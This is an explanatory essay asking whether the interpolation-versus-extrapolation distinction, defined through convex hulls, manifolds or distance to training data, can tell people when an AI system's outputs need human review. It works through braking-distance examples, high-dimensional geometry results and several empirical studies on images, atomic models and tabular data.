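# Can the interpolation versus extrapolation distinction tell us when AI needs human oversight?

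## The argument that AI needs people outside its training data

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Both terms are older than machine learning. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites definitions from the 1940s by Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener, who studied quantities that vary randomly over time. They used extrapolation to mean predicting the future of such a quantity, and interpolation to mean estimating its value at a moment between two observations.

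Many people think an artificial intelligence (AI) system is dependable when it interpolates within the examples it learned from, but not when it has to extrapolate beyond them. They conclude that people should step in when a case falls outside those examples, and should decide what the system is for. If they are right, a hospital or a carmaker could use the distinction to work out which of a system's decisions need human oversight, meaning monitoring by people with the power to correct, override or stop the system.

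A rule like that would be very useful. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) asks when people are justified in basing their beliefs on AI outputs. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, a model that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data suggest that a high share of those predictions are very accurate. This record seems to justify believing the model's next prediction too, though how strongly depends on how much the next case resembles the earlier ones. Beisbart also notes that even computer scientists struggle to explain why some models do so well on new data.

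### Fitting a curve to braking distances

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers until the formula's outputs match a set of examples, the training data.

Suppose a car's true braking distance in metres is the square of its speed in km/h divided by 200, which is roughly right for hard braking on a dry road. An experimenter who does not know this rule measures five stops, at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 km/h, and gets 8, 12.5, 19, 24.5 and 32 metres. The reading at 60 km/h is a metre too long because of ordinary measurement error. The simplest model to try is a straight line, which has two parameters. The best-fitting line gives a distance of 0.6 times the speed, minus 16.8, and it misses each measurement by less than a metre.

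That is only a start, since the experimenter already knew those five distances. The experimenter therefore measures four more stops, at 45, 55, 65 and 75 km/h, and keeps them out of the fitting to use as test data. If the new measurements are accurate, the line misses them by at most 1.1 metres, hardly worse than before. A model generalises if it does well on cases it was not fitted to. Statisticians call the difference between its error on the training data and its error on new cases the generalisation gap. In practice, developers usually hold back two sets of data. As François Chollet and Matthew Watson explain in their 2025 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, each time a developer adjusts a model's design after looking at held-back data, some information about those data leaks into the model, so the final test needs examples that have played no part in any decision.

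All four test speeds lie between 40 and 80 km/h, so predicting their stopping distances is interpolation. At 130 km/h the line predicts 61 metres, but the true distance is 84.5. At 20 km/h it predicts a stopping distance of minus five metres. Both predictions are extrapolation, and the test could not reveal these errors because its data came from the same range of speeds as the training data. Standard learning theory has the same restriction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory assumes the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution.

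A model interpolates when it makes a prediction for an input within the range of its training data, and extrapolates when the input is outside that range. Both terms depend on how "range" is defined. For speeds, the range obviously runs from the lowest to the highest, but for photographs or sentences somebody has to define it.

### A second meaning of interpolation

Machine-learning researchers also say a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data with zero error. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with the other sense of interpolation, which concerns where an input lies relative to the training data, and the braking data show why.

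A curve with five parameters (a fourth-degree polynomial) can pass exactly through all five measurements, which puts it in the interpolation regime, meaning that it has zero training error. Between 40 and 80 km/h, it misses the four test stops by about 0.7 metres at most, which is better than the straight line. But it extrapolates very badly, giving a braking distance of roughly 625 metres at 130 km/h. All of that error comes from the one-metre error in the reading at 60 km/h. With a correct reading there, the curve would have been exactly right at every speed.

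The zero-error sense matters to researchers because large neural networks routinely reach zero error on their training data. Statisticians traditionally took a perfect fit as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data along with the pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that challenged this view. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, which left no pattern to learn. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and did badly on test images. With the true labels, the same networks had low error on both training and test images. Later experiments by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues varied the size of the model. As the model grew, error on test data first fell, then rose as the model approached the "interpolation threshold", the size at which it can just fit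 all the training data. Past that size, the error fell again.

Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term benign interpolation for cases where a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. Why this happens is still an open question, but it is separate from the question of oversight. The argument for human oversight depends on whether a new input lies inside or outside the training data, while zero training error only measures how well the model fits data it has already seen.

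### The argument in four premises

People rarely set the argument out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. There is a fact about whether a given input lies inside a model's training data.
2. The model is reliable on inputs inside and less reliable on inputs outside.
3. People can know which side an input lies on before the model acts on it.
4. Setting goals is work that lies outside the training data.

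Therefore people should review what lies outside, and should keep control of goals.

The argument for reviewing unfamiliar cases rests on the first three premises. Without the third, the first two would still explain why a model had failed, but only afterwards. The second is close to conventional wisdom in the field. Balestriero and colleagues call it "commonly agreed upon" that an algorithm's performance drops as it moves from interpolation to extrapolation, though they go on to dispute that claim.

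The fourth premise concerns goal-setting, which means deciding what a system should aim at, as distinct from how it gets there. According to the premise, the training data do not cover this task, so a model is unreliable at it for the same reason it is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test of something close to this, using interactive, turn-based environments that never tell the AI agent what the objective is. It defines goal-setting as the ability to identify "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". Whether people should keep the choice of goals even from a system that has this ability is a separate question, and some reasons for saying yes do not depend on training data.

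The argument also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that people do better than the model outside its training data. If a radiologist can interpret an unusual scan no better than the software can, passing it to the radiologist helps little.

### Who makes the argument

Jeremy Howard's ULMFiT project helped establish the practice of training a language model on general text before adapting it to a task. In the March 2026 interview *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he said that language models are good at combining what they have read but cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution, or at least cannot do it well. He compared them to fitted curves, which "disappear off into space in wild directions" past the edge of the data, and said he saw a model go from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid" several times a day in research work. AI's mathematical results later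 in 2026 have made Howard's claim harder to defend, but people still hold similar views. In August 2026, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind held that current models cannot make the intellectual "leap" to a new idea, according to *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* (Imperatrice, 2026).

Howard discussed what models can do; Darkhan Bilyalov and Luis Rojas-Solórzano, of Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan, also discuss what people should do about it. In *GenAI can join the dots, so teach students to draw new lines* (Times Higher Education, 2026), they picture everything people explicitly know as dots on a graph. AI connects dots where they are crowded, while people use basic rules and principles to draw lines into the empty space. They warn that where data are sparse, AI may produce hallucinations, which are fluent but unsupported statements. They want universities to train "extrapolators" who check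 AI outputs and take responsibility for decisions. They also state the assumption about human superiority explicitly, and expect it to hold permanently because of human creativity, empathy and ethical judgement.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, makes a more developed version of the argument in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, an essay written when driverless taxis were new to San Francisco. The essay divides AI into three kinds. Cognitive automation encodes human abstractions in software that does tasks people normally do. Programmers can write the rules by hand or fit a curve to a dense sample of labelled examples. The fitted curve works as what Chollet calls an "interpolative database", which returns blends of those examples. Cognitive assistance puts the same technology to a different use, such as an image generator inside a designer's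 software. Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that sets its own goals in an open-ended way and adapts to circumstances its creators never foresaw. Chollet classed nearly all AI at the time as automation and considered autonomy science fiction.

Autonomy in this sense combines two abilities, coping with the unfamiliar and choosing goals, so the contrast with automation can be used to support both halves of the argument's conclusion. Chollet himself offered more of a forecast than a rule. He concluded that automation will not develop a will of its own, however much it improves.

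Chollet still draws the contrast in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, now between automatons and intelligent agents. He argues that deep-learning models handle "known unknowns", variations that their developers anticipated and the training data cover thoroughly, such as the camera angle in photographs of pets, whereas people handle situations for which they have little or no data. In one of the book's examples, an image classifier that never trained on sofas labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. But Chollet grants that AI changed in 2024, when developers began building systems that search or learn while they work on the test problem. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to resist memorised answers, at about $200 a puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000 a puzzle. Chollet saw these results as the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence"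 in an AI model.

### Three jobs for people

"People should step in" can mean several things. The most familiar is that people review single outputs, which is mostly what Bilyalov and Rojas-Solórzano mean by a "human override". In their example, engineering students ask an AI to design a lightweight bracket. They state the assumptions behind the design, verify the units, test it against safety factors, fatigue limits and cost, and record in a short memo what they accepted or rejected and why. A reviewer has to repeat this work for every output, so if only the unfamiliar cases are to be reviewed, someone or something has to sort the inputs one by one.

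A company can instead limit the conditions in which a system operates. When Chollet wrote about driverless cars, the industry had spent about $100 billion over ten years, and the cars could handle "a controlled subset of all possible driving situations" in a couple of cities. An automated system's operational design domain is the written list of conditions in which it is designed to operate. People use their judgement in advance, when they decide which streets and weather to include, so nobody has to approve each steering decision.

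Choosing a model's goals is a different task from checking or restricting its predictions. In the braking example, a person could check the model's figure for 130 km/h, or the carmaker could switch the model off above 80. Neither step would settle whether the car should stop in the shortest possible distance or brake more gently for the sake of its passengers and the driver behind. The person who decides that may never look at a prediction, and a company could in principle review every output of a system without anyone having thought about its goals.

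### What a useful boundary has to do

To act on this argument, someone has to draw a line between what is inside the training data and what is outside it. That line has to meet three requirements to be useful for oversight.

"Outside the training data" has to be defined in advance, rather than used as a name for wherever the model turned out to be wrong. Howard described getting a foolish answer and realising from it that the conversation had left the training distribution. That diagnosis may well be correct, but it came after the answer, and a reviewer needs it before anyone uses the answer.

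The boundary between inside and outside also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer could count any input as outside unless it appears exactly in the training data. This definition is clear, and a computer can check it, but it puts the four test stops outside along with the stop at 130 km/h, even though the straight line worked fine on those four. The separation does not have to be perfect, but errors need to be a good deal more common outside the boundary than inside it, because wrong answers inside go out unchecked and right answers outside use up reviewers' time.

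The distinction must also be computable from the input alone, quickly enough to leave time to act. One natural definition counts an input as outside the training data if the process that generated the data would never produce it. But nobody has access to that process. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that learning theory starts from a distribution that is real but unknown. The developer has only a sample from it, so a computer has to use some substitute for the distribution.

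For the braking model, "between 40 and 80 km/h" meets all three requirements. The experimenter can set this range before any more cars brake, the straight line is wrong by about a metre inside the range and by 23 metres at 130 km/h, and checking a speed against two numbers is quick. But "between" has no obvious meaning for even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, which at 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, whereas a speed is one.

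## The convex hull definition and what high dimension does to it

The convex hull extends the idea of a range from one variable, such as speed, to any number of variables. It is the smallest convex region containing all the training points, and a region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With two variables, the hull is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched tight around the points. By this definition, a model interpolates when a new input is inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates otherwise.

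In symbols, a new point x is in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if there are weights λ₁, …, λ_N such that

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N = 1.

In other words, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points.

### Slow cars with hot brakes

Suppose the experimenter with the braking data now records brake temperature as well as speed, and trains a model on three stops: 20 km/h with the brakes at 10°C, 80 km/h at 90°C, and 60 km/h at 40°C. A stop at 55 km/h and 45°C is inside the hull, because it is an average of the three with weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half.

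Then a car reaches the bottom of a mountain road doing 20 km/h with its brakes at 90°C. Each number is within the range of the training data. But the other two training stops were faster than 20 km/h, so a weighted average equals 20 only if all the weight is on the first stop, and that car had cold brakes. The mountain stop is therefore outside the hull. The equations would have a solution if negative weights were allowed (15/7, 16/7 and −24/7), so the definition requires every weight to be at least zero.

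Subtracting speed from temperature also shows that the mountain stop is outside the hull, because it scores 70 while the training stops score −10, 10 and −20. A point is outside the hull exactly when some weighted combination of the variables gives it a higher score than every training point. Adding variables creates more combinations on which this can happen, so it becomes harder for a new point to fall inside the hull.

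With thousands of training points, a computer can run the test as a linear programme, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the weights. Each variable gives one equation, another equation makes the weights sum to one, and an inequality for each training point prevents its weight from being negative. Linear programmes usually maximise or minimise something, but here the solver only has to find a set of weights that works or show that none exists.

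The solver doesn't have to construct the hull, which would be impractical for large tables because a hull of n points in k variables can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces. The political scientists King and Zeng worked out this shortcut for their field's data in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), and reported that it finished in seconds even with very many variables. So the hull meets two of the requirements for a useful boundary. A developer can fix it before the model makes any predictions, and a computer can check whether an input falls inside it from the input alone. The remaining question is whether wrong answers are much more common outside the hull.

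### Why new points land outside

In a simplified version of a handwritten digit image, each of the 784 pixels is either black (0) or white (1). A weighted average of training images is 0 at a pixel only if every image that contributes to it is 0 there, and 1 only if they are all 1. So a new image can equal such an average only if every contributing image matches it at every pixel, which makes each one a copy. The hull test therefore counts a new image as outside unless it exactly duplicates a training image, and a boundary that admits only duplicates was not useful even for the braking data.

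Treating the distinction as a matter of degree does not help much, because of how volume behaves in high dimension. In a two-dimensional disc, 81% of the area lies within nine-tenths of the radius. In a 30-dimensional ball that share is 4%, and in 100 dimensions it is about 0.003%. Nearly all the volume is close to the surface, where the hull of a limited sample does not reach. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this argument to conclude that generalisation on high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

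Balestriero and colleagues quantify the problem using a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. They state it for N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that the new point falls in the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. The threshold is about 1,100 points for d = 30, about 10^13 for d = 100, and about 10^115 for d = 784, the size of a digit image.

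Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem is about the points already in a sample. If the sample is somewhat smaller than 2^(d/2), it is nearly certain that every point is a corner of the hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the rest. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) proves a version for any fixed d, and in 30 dimensions it gives at least a 95% chance that all of 7,300 random points are corners. In samples much larger than 2^(d/2), at least one point will probably be inside the hull of the others. But one such point among thousands doesn't make a new point almost certain to land inside.

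Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the right formula for a single new point. If N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2) for some fixed positive x, the chance that the point lands in the hull approaches e^(−x). A one-half chance therefore takes roughly 10^20 points for d = 30 and 10^93 for d = 100. These are estimates from a limit formula, and the true figures are if anything larger. With 1,100 points in 30 dimensions, an inequality that György Elekes proved in 1986 caps the chance at N/2^d, or about one in a million. Correcting the slip strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case, since it makes interpolation even rarer than they thought.

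Real data do not fill a ball evenly, but the ball is not an unusual case. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that for a broad class of distributions (log-concave ones on convex bodies), the sample size must grow at least exponentially with d before the sample's hull takes up a significant share of the volume.

The exact centre of the data is much easier to enclose. For well-behaved distributions that are symmetric about their centre, *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) puts the number of samples needed for an even chance of enclosing it at 2d, or 1,568 for d = 784. But the centre of a collection of digit images is a grey smudge, and much of the hull consists of similar blends, such as a half-strength 3 on top of a half-strength 8, which a model would not be asked to read in practice.

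### Which dimension counts

A natural objection is that a digit is less complex than its 784 pixels imply. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded features, here 784. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data, which can be much smaller. For example, if the pictures all show one object at different angles of rotation, the angle is enough to specify each picture. Real data might therefore be simple enough for new cases to fall inside the hull after all.

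Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data, using 500,000 simulated trials to estimate how often a new point lands in the hull. For points from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that spreads in all d dimensions, the sample had to grow exponentially with d to keep that chance constant. The same was true for points from a single continuous curve that bends through d dimensions, even though the curve's intrinsic dimension is always 1. But when they kept Gaussian data in a flat four-dimensional space and added ambient dimensions around it, the required sample did not grow.

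The relevant dimension is therefore the hull dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the angle, specifies any point on it, but a hull dimension of 2, because no straight line contains it. Every point on a circle is outside the hull of any other points on it, as a figure in the REx paper illustrates. The paper's text attributes the problem to high intrinsic dimension, but the figure shows that it can occur even when the intrinsic dimension is 1, if the data lie on a curve.

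The definition still fails when some of the data lie inside the circle. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers a distribution with nearly all its probability on the circle and a small remainder, ε, spread over the inside. The hull of any finite training set contains at most ε of the probability, so even with two variables, almost all new data can fall outside the hull.

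### Photographs and their embeddings

Balestriero and colleagues then measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They reduced the number of dimensions in two ways. In the first, they cut out a patch from the centre of every image and gradually enlarged it. In the second, they blurred and shrank the whole image, which keeps the overall layout but loses the detail.

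Patches are a fair test because a weighted average of training images that reproduces a whole picture also reproduces its centre, so enlarging the patch can push a test image out of the hull but never bring one in. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and became negligible well before the patches reached full size. The rate differed across the three collections, which Balestriero and colleagues attribute to differences in hull dimension. ImageNet patches had the lowest hull dimension, presumably because a small patch from a large photograph is often nearly one colour, so its pixels vary together.

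Pixels may also be the wrong place to look. A trained network turns an image into a learned representation, also called an embedding, which is a list of internal coordinates that its last layer uses to pick a label. Balestriero and colleagues ran the hull test on the 512 coordinates of ResNet18, a common image classifier, keeping 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. For comparison, they used the same network before any training, and a random projection, which just mixes the pixels with random weights. These are the shares of ImageNet test images inside the training hull:

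| Coordinates kept, out of 512 | Random projection | Untrained ResNet18 | Trained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 22% | 3% | 1% |

Even with a million training images, almost no test images fall inside the hull at 30 coordinates, and using all 512 could not increase that number. Slightly fewer fall inside with the trained network than with the untrained one. However, the randomly chosen coordinates may not be the ones that matter to the classifier, and Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot later challenged the result on its choice of representation.

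Two-dimensional maps of a dataset can make points outside the hull look as if they are inside it. Balestriero and colleagues took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and plotted them with eight popular methods for drawing data in two dimensions. Many corners appeared to lie among the others in the resulting pictures. A new case that appears in the middle of the points on such a map may still be outside the hull of the data in its original dimensions.

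### A warning light that is always on

If nearly every high-dimensional input is outside the hull, membership cannot separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the hull fails as a warning sign for such data. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 new digits and the hull test flags all of them. Reviewers receive all of them whether the model has misread 50 or 5,000, and the flag does not help them find the mistakes.

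A chemistry study by Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, provides a more direct check, with measured errors. It tested models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, much faster than the quantum-mechanical calculations they learn from. Many chemists had attributed the accuracy of such models to the test structures lying between the training structures. The study used three sources of data: liquid water for training with ice for testing, six chemical elements, and a cluster of 13 gold atoms at various temperatures. When the researchers described each atom's surroundings with the two most informative coordinates, every test case was inside the training hull. With 10 to 20 coordinates, almost none were, apart from some exact duplicates. The models needed these higher dimensions to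 reach their best accuracy, so they were most accurate when most test cases counted as extrapolation.

Zeni and colleagues concluded that hull membership gives no information about the accuracy of these models. They found that accuracy does track how densely the training data fill the neighbourhood of a new case, which they estimated from the volume around the case that holds its nearest training points. In both datasets where they tried this, the elements and the gold cluster, errors on forces tended to be larger where the training points were sparser, though the exact relationship varied with the system and the model.

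King and Zeng have a serious defence of the hull test. In 2008 Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected that the test was too conservative, because more cases fall outside the hull when there are more variables or fewer rows. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the test should behave this way. If ten variables are each divided into ten bands, there are 10^10 combinations, and a table of 1,000 rows leaves almost all of them empty. When King and Zeng reran their critics' simulation, the average distance from a case to its nearest match also grew as variables were added or rows removed.

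Their concern is model dependence, the degree to which an answer depends on the choice of model instead of the data. Their 2006 article proves that if two models agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, their predictions at a distance D from that centre can differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) × D. This limit grows with distance, which allows larger disagreements that the data cannot settle. The straight line and the five-parameter curve for braking distance nearly agree between 40 and 80 km/h, but differ by more than 560 metres at 130 km/h.

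This defence seems right. Training images alone do not determine the label of a new image, so a classifier also relies on assumptions built into its design. But a reviewer needs to know for which images those assumptions fail, and a test that puts every new image outside the convex hull cannot identify them.

### How far outside?

The convex hull definition ignores how far outside the hull a point is, so a model's success outside the hull doesn't show that it can be trusted a long way from its data. Balestriero and colleagues lean somewhat towards that conclusion when they argue, from the "super-human performances" of existing models, that extrapolation is not necessarily to be avoided. Their claim is true under the hull definition. If 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle, a new point on the circle halfway between two neighbours is outside the hull by about five millionths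 of the radius, and almost any smooth model would handle it. The stop at 130 km/h is also outside the hull, but by 50 km/h.

The images in these experiments are closer to the first case in one important respect, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Good results on them are evidence about new cases of the same kind, but only weak evidence about cases of a different kind. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also found that every test image was outside the training hull, and called the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

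Balestriero and colleagues dispute that models do worse when they extrapolate, but none of their experiments compares a model's accuracy inside the convex hull of its training data with its accuracy outside. They showed that hardly any new images fall inside the hull, which leaves little to compare. In smaller tables of data, enough new points fall inside to make the comparison.

### Tables with a few columns

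Researchers who work with a handful of variables still use the hull, with reason. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) fits a statistical model to particle physics measurements. The model performs poorly beyond the measured range, so the paper restricts its predictions to the hull. King and Zeng applied the test to a dataset on state failure, with columns such as trade openness, infant mortality and population density. The hypothetical cases of Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996 were outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the data included autocracies that were otherwise similar. When they changed every autocracy into a full democracy and vice versa, 28.4% of the 5,814 cases (one country in one year) fell inside. These results match what someone who knows the countries might expect.

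Even here, being inside the hull doesn't guarantee good evidence. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* says there may be a void in the middle of the data, and recommends measuring distance to the data as well. *Everything all at once* (2025), which uses a seven-dimensional hull for exposure to seven pesticides, also warns that parts of the hull may contain no data.

Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, measured how much the hull is worth on tables, a question that also arises for income, credit and patient records. They trained three kinds of classifier on 109 public datasets, with between 2 and 3,758 features, and scored the test cases inside and outside the hull separately. Their measure was the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier. (Their printed version of the linear programme omits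 the condition that weights cannot be negative. This is presumably a slip, since without it almost every test case would count as inside in most tables with more rows than columns.)

| Classifier | F1 inside the hull | F1 outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three models did worse outside the hull, so the conventional view holds on average for these tables. But the gap is modest. The random forest fell short of a perfect score by 0.12 inside the hull and 0.18 outside. If a bank sent every outside case to a loan officer, the officer would mostly review cases the model had already got right, while a good share of the model's mistakes would go unchecked.

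## Interpolation inside a learned representation

The convex hull of a set of digit images includes grey blends that nobody would write and excludes nearly all new handwritten digits. A definition of range that followed the shape of the data might work better. Chollet and others have such a definition in mind when they say that neural networks interpolate, even though few new images fall inside the hull.

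### The manifold hypothesis

There are 256^784 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and hardly any of them look like digits. *Deep Learning with Python* explains that the ones that do are connected. A slightly altered 4 is still a 4, and a chain of small changes leads from any digit to any other through images that all look more or less like handwriting. The chain has to curve, because a straight line between two digits would pass through grey blends of the two.

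A manifold is a space that looks flat up close but may curve through a larger space. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are recorded features. If so, digit images have a low intrinsic dimension, and their hull dimension is high because the manifold bends.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) gives the example of mobile phone locations plotted in three dimensions. They all lie on the Earth's surface, so interpolating between two of them means moving along a great circle. The midpoint of the straight line from London to New York is inside the convex hull of the phones but about 600 km underground.

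Chollet uses the hypothesis to explain why deep learning works. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras blog, he compared the data to a crumpled sheet of paper that a network's layers gradually flatten. On the flattened sheet, a new input lies between familiar ones, and the network can blend their outputs. This works only if the training examples cover the sheet densely, especially near the boundaries between categories, where a small step changes the right answer.

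Chollet calls the resulting ability local generalisation. He defines it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of that distribution. In the 2017 post, he argues that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the Moon, whereas engineers can work from physics and succeed within a few attempts.

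In the same post, Chollet also wrote that no amount of training data would let a deep-learning model turn a product description into working code, which AI models now do routinely. Perhaps these models do more than interpolate, or perhaps their training data cover the manifold of useful programs much better than he expected. The manifold hypothesis doesn't specify where a manifold ends or how densely training data must cover it for interpolation to work, so someone has to measure both to settle this.

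The hypothesis may also be too broad. *Deep Learning with Python* applies it to all natural data, including language. Language models represent text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own list of numbers. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports a statistical test of whether the space around each token is as smooth as a manifold would require, and the test often rejected smoothness in several open language models. The test covered only the numbers assigned to single tokens, so whole sentences might still form a manifold in a model's later layers.

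### A straight line that bends

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the reply that interpolation happens inside the network, so they ran the hull test on a classifier's internal coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argued in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that those were still the wrong coordinates.

He gives an example with two neurons and a stimulus that varies along a line, as the pitch of a note does. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred value and less strongly on either side. The training set consists of two stimuli, and the new stimuli all lie between them. On the line, every new stimulus is inside the hull, because the hull is the interval between the two training points. But if we describe each stimulus by the two neurons' responses, all the new ones are outside the hull.

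For example, suppose the neurons' preferred values are 0 and 1, and each neuron's response is e^(−s²), where s is the distance between the input and the neuron's preferred value.

| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 1 (training) | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

In any weighted average of the neurons' responses to the two training stimuli, the values sum to 1.37. The responses to the new stimulus sum to 1.56, so they cannot be such an average. The straight line of stimuli has become a curve in the space of neural responses. A real network has hundreds of units in its last hidden layer, so a simple set of inputs can curve through many more dimensions.

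### Squeezing the last hidden layer

Bonnasse-Gahot then looked for such a simple space inside trained networks. He trained classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the ten-category version of CIFAR. Each classifier had 128 units in its last hidden layer. To estimate how many dimensions are needed to describe these units' activity, he used an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer called the bottleneck. He tried bottlenecks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units.

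After training the autoencoder, he fed its reconstructions into the original, unchanged classifier and measured the accuracy. If the accuracy held up, the bottleneck had preserved the information the classifier used. He checked the method on artificial data whose intrinsic dimension he had set, and it recovered the right number.

A bottleneck of eight units, and sometimes four, was enough to keep the accuracy of the real classifiers. The more accurate classifiers needed fewer dimensions. With bottlenecks of 2, 4 or 8 units, almost all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and with 16 units about half did. Balestriero and colleagues had found almost no test images inside the hull when they used 30 of a network's own coordinates.

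Bonnasse-Gahot concluded that typical networks do interpolate, even by the hull definition. That may be right, but the hull still doesn't work as a warning sign. The classifiers misread some images, and a test that puts nearly every image inside the hull can't identify those any better than a test that puts nearly every image outside. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because MNIST has 60,000 training images, and in two or four dimensions that many points will enclose almost any new point from the same source.

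The even split at 16 units was more useful, because it let Bonnasse-Gahot compare hull membership with distance. He used logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether an image would be labeled correctly. The inputs were whether the image was inside the hull and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the stronger predictor. Images far from all the training images were more likely to be mislabeled even inside the hull, and images just outside it but close to a training image usually got the right label. Being inside the hull raised the chance of a correct label for some networks, but not reliably across all of them. For the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers anyway, some ways of measuring distance did not show the link between distance and correct labels.

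Zeni and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about models of atoms a year earlier, using density instead of distance, so the finding is not limited to images. But Bonnasse-Gahot's networks were tiny by current standards. Some had three hidden layers, the others had one to three blocks of image filters, and all chose among ten labels. He limited his claim to "the simple models that we consider here". His test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so even the distant ones were still fairly close to the training data.

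### A larger model and another kind of distance

*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured distance from the training data in a much larger model, SiT-XL, which generates ImageNet-style photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy copies of its training images, and creates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to an image made up of d numbers moves the image a distance of very nearly σ√d. The noisy copies of each training image (after some rescaling) therefore form a thin shell around it.

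The study divided the distance between a half-finished image and each training image by σ√d, then looked for the training image whose ratio was closest to 1. During training, that ratio stayed very near 1. When SiT-XL generated new images, the ratio moved away from 1 early in the process, so most of the generation took place away from the noisy images used in training.

This test differs from Bonnasse-Gahot's because it concerns the images a generator works on instead of the last hidden layer of a classifier. But it should make people cautious about extending his conclusion to large models. By a reasonable definition of distance, SiT-XL extrapolates during most of its ordinary use and still produces convincing pictures.

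Distance between images also need not match what a network treats as similar. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, compared inputs by their tangent features, which record how sensitive the network's output is to a small change in each parameter. In symbols, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) is the list of sensitivities for x. The value is high when a change to the parameters that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. A correction that training makes for one of them then carries over to the other.

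In 2020 Pedro Domingos showed that if a model learns by very small steps of gradient descent, its output for any input equals its output before training plus a contribution from every training example. The size of each contribution depends on the similarity between that example and the input, added up over training. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to the methods developers use in practice, which take larger steps and work from random batches of examples. The formula gives some support to the claim that networks only blend their training data. But the contributions can be negative, unlike the weights in a convex hull, and the formula holds for wrong predictions as well as right ones, so it cannot be used to separate them.

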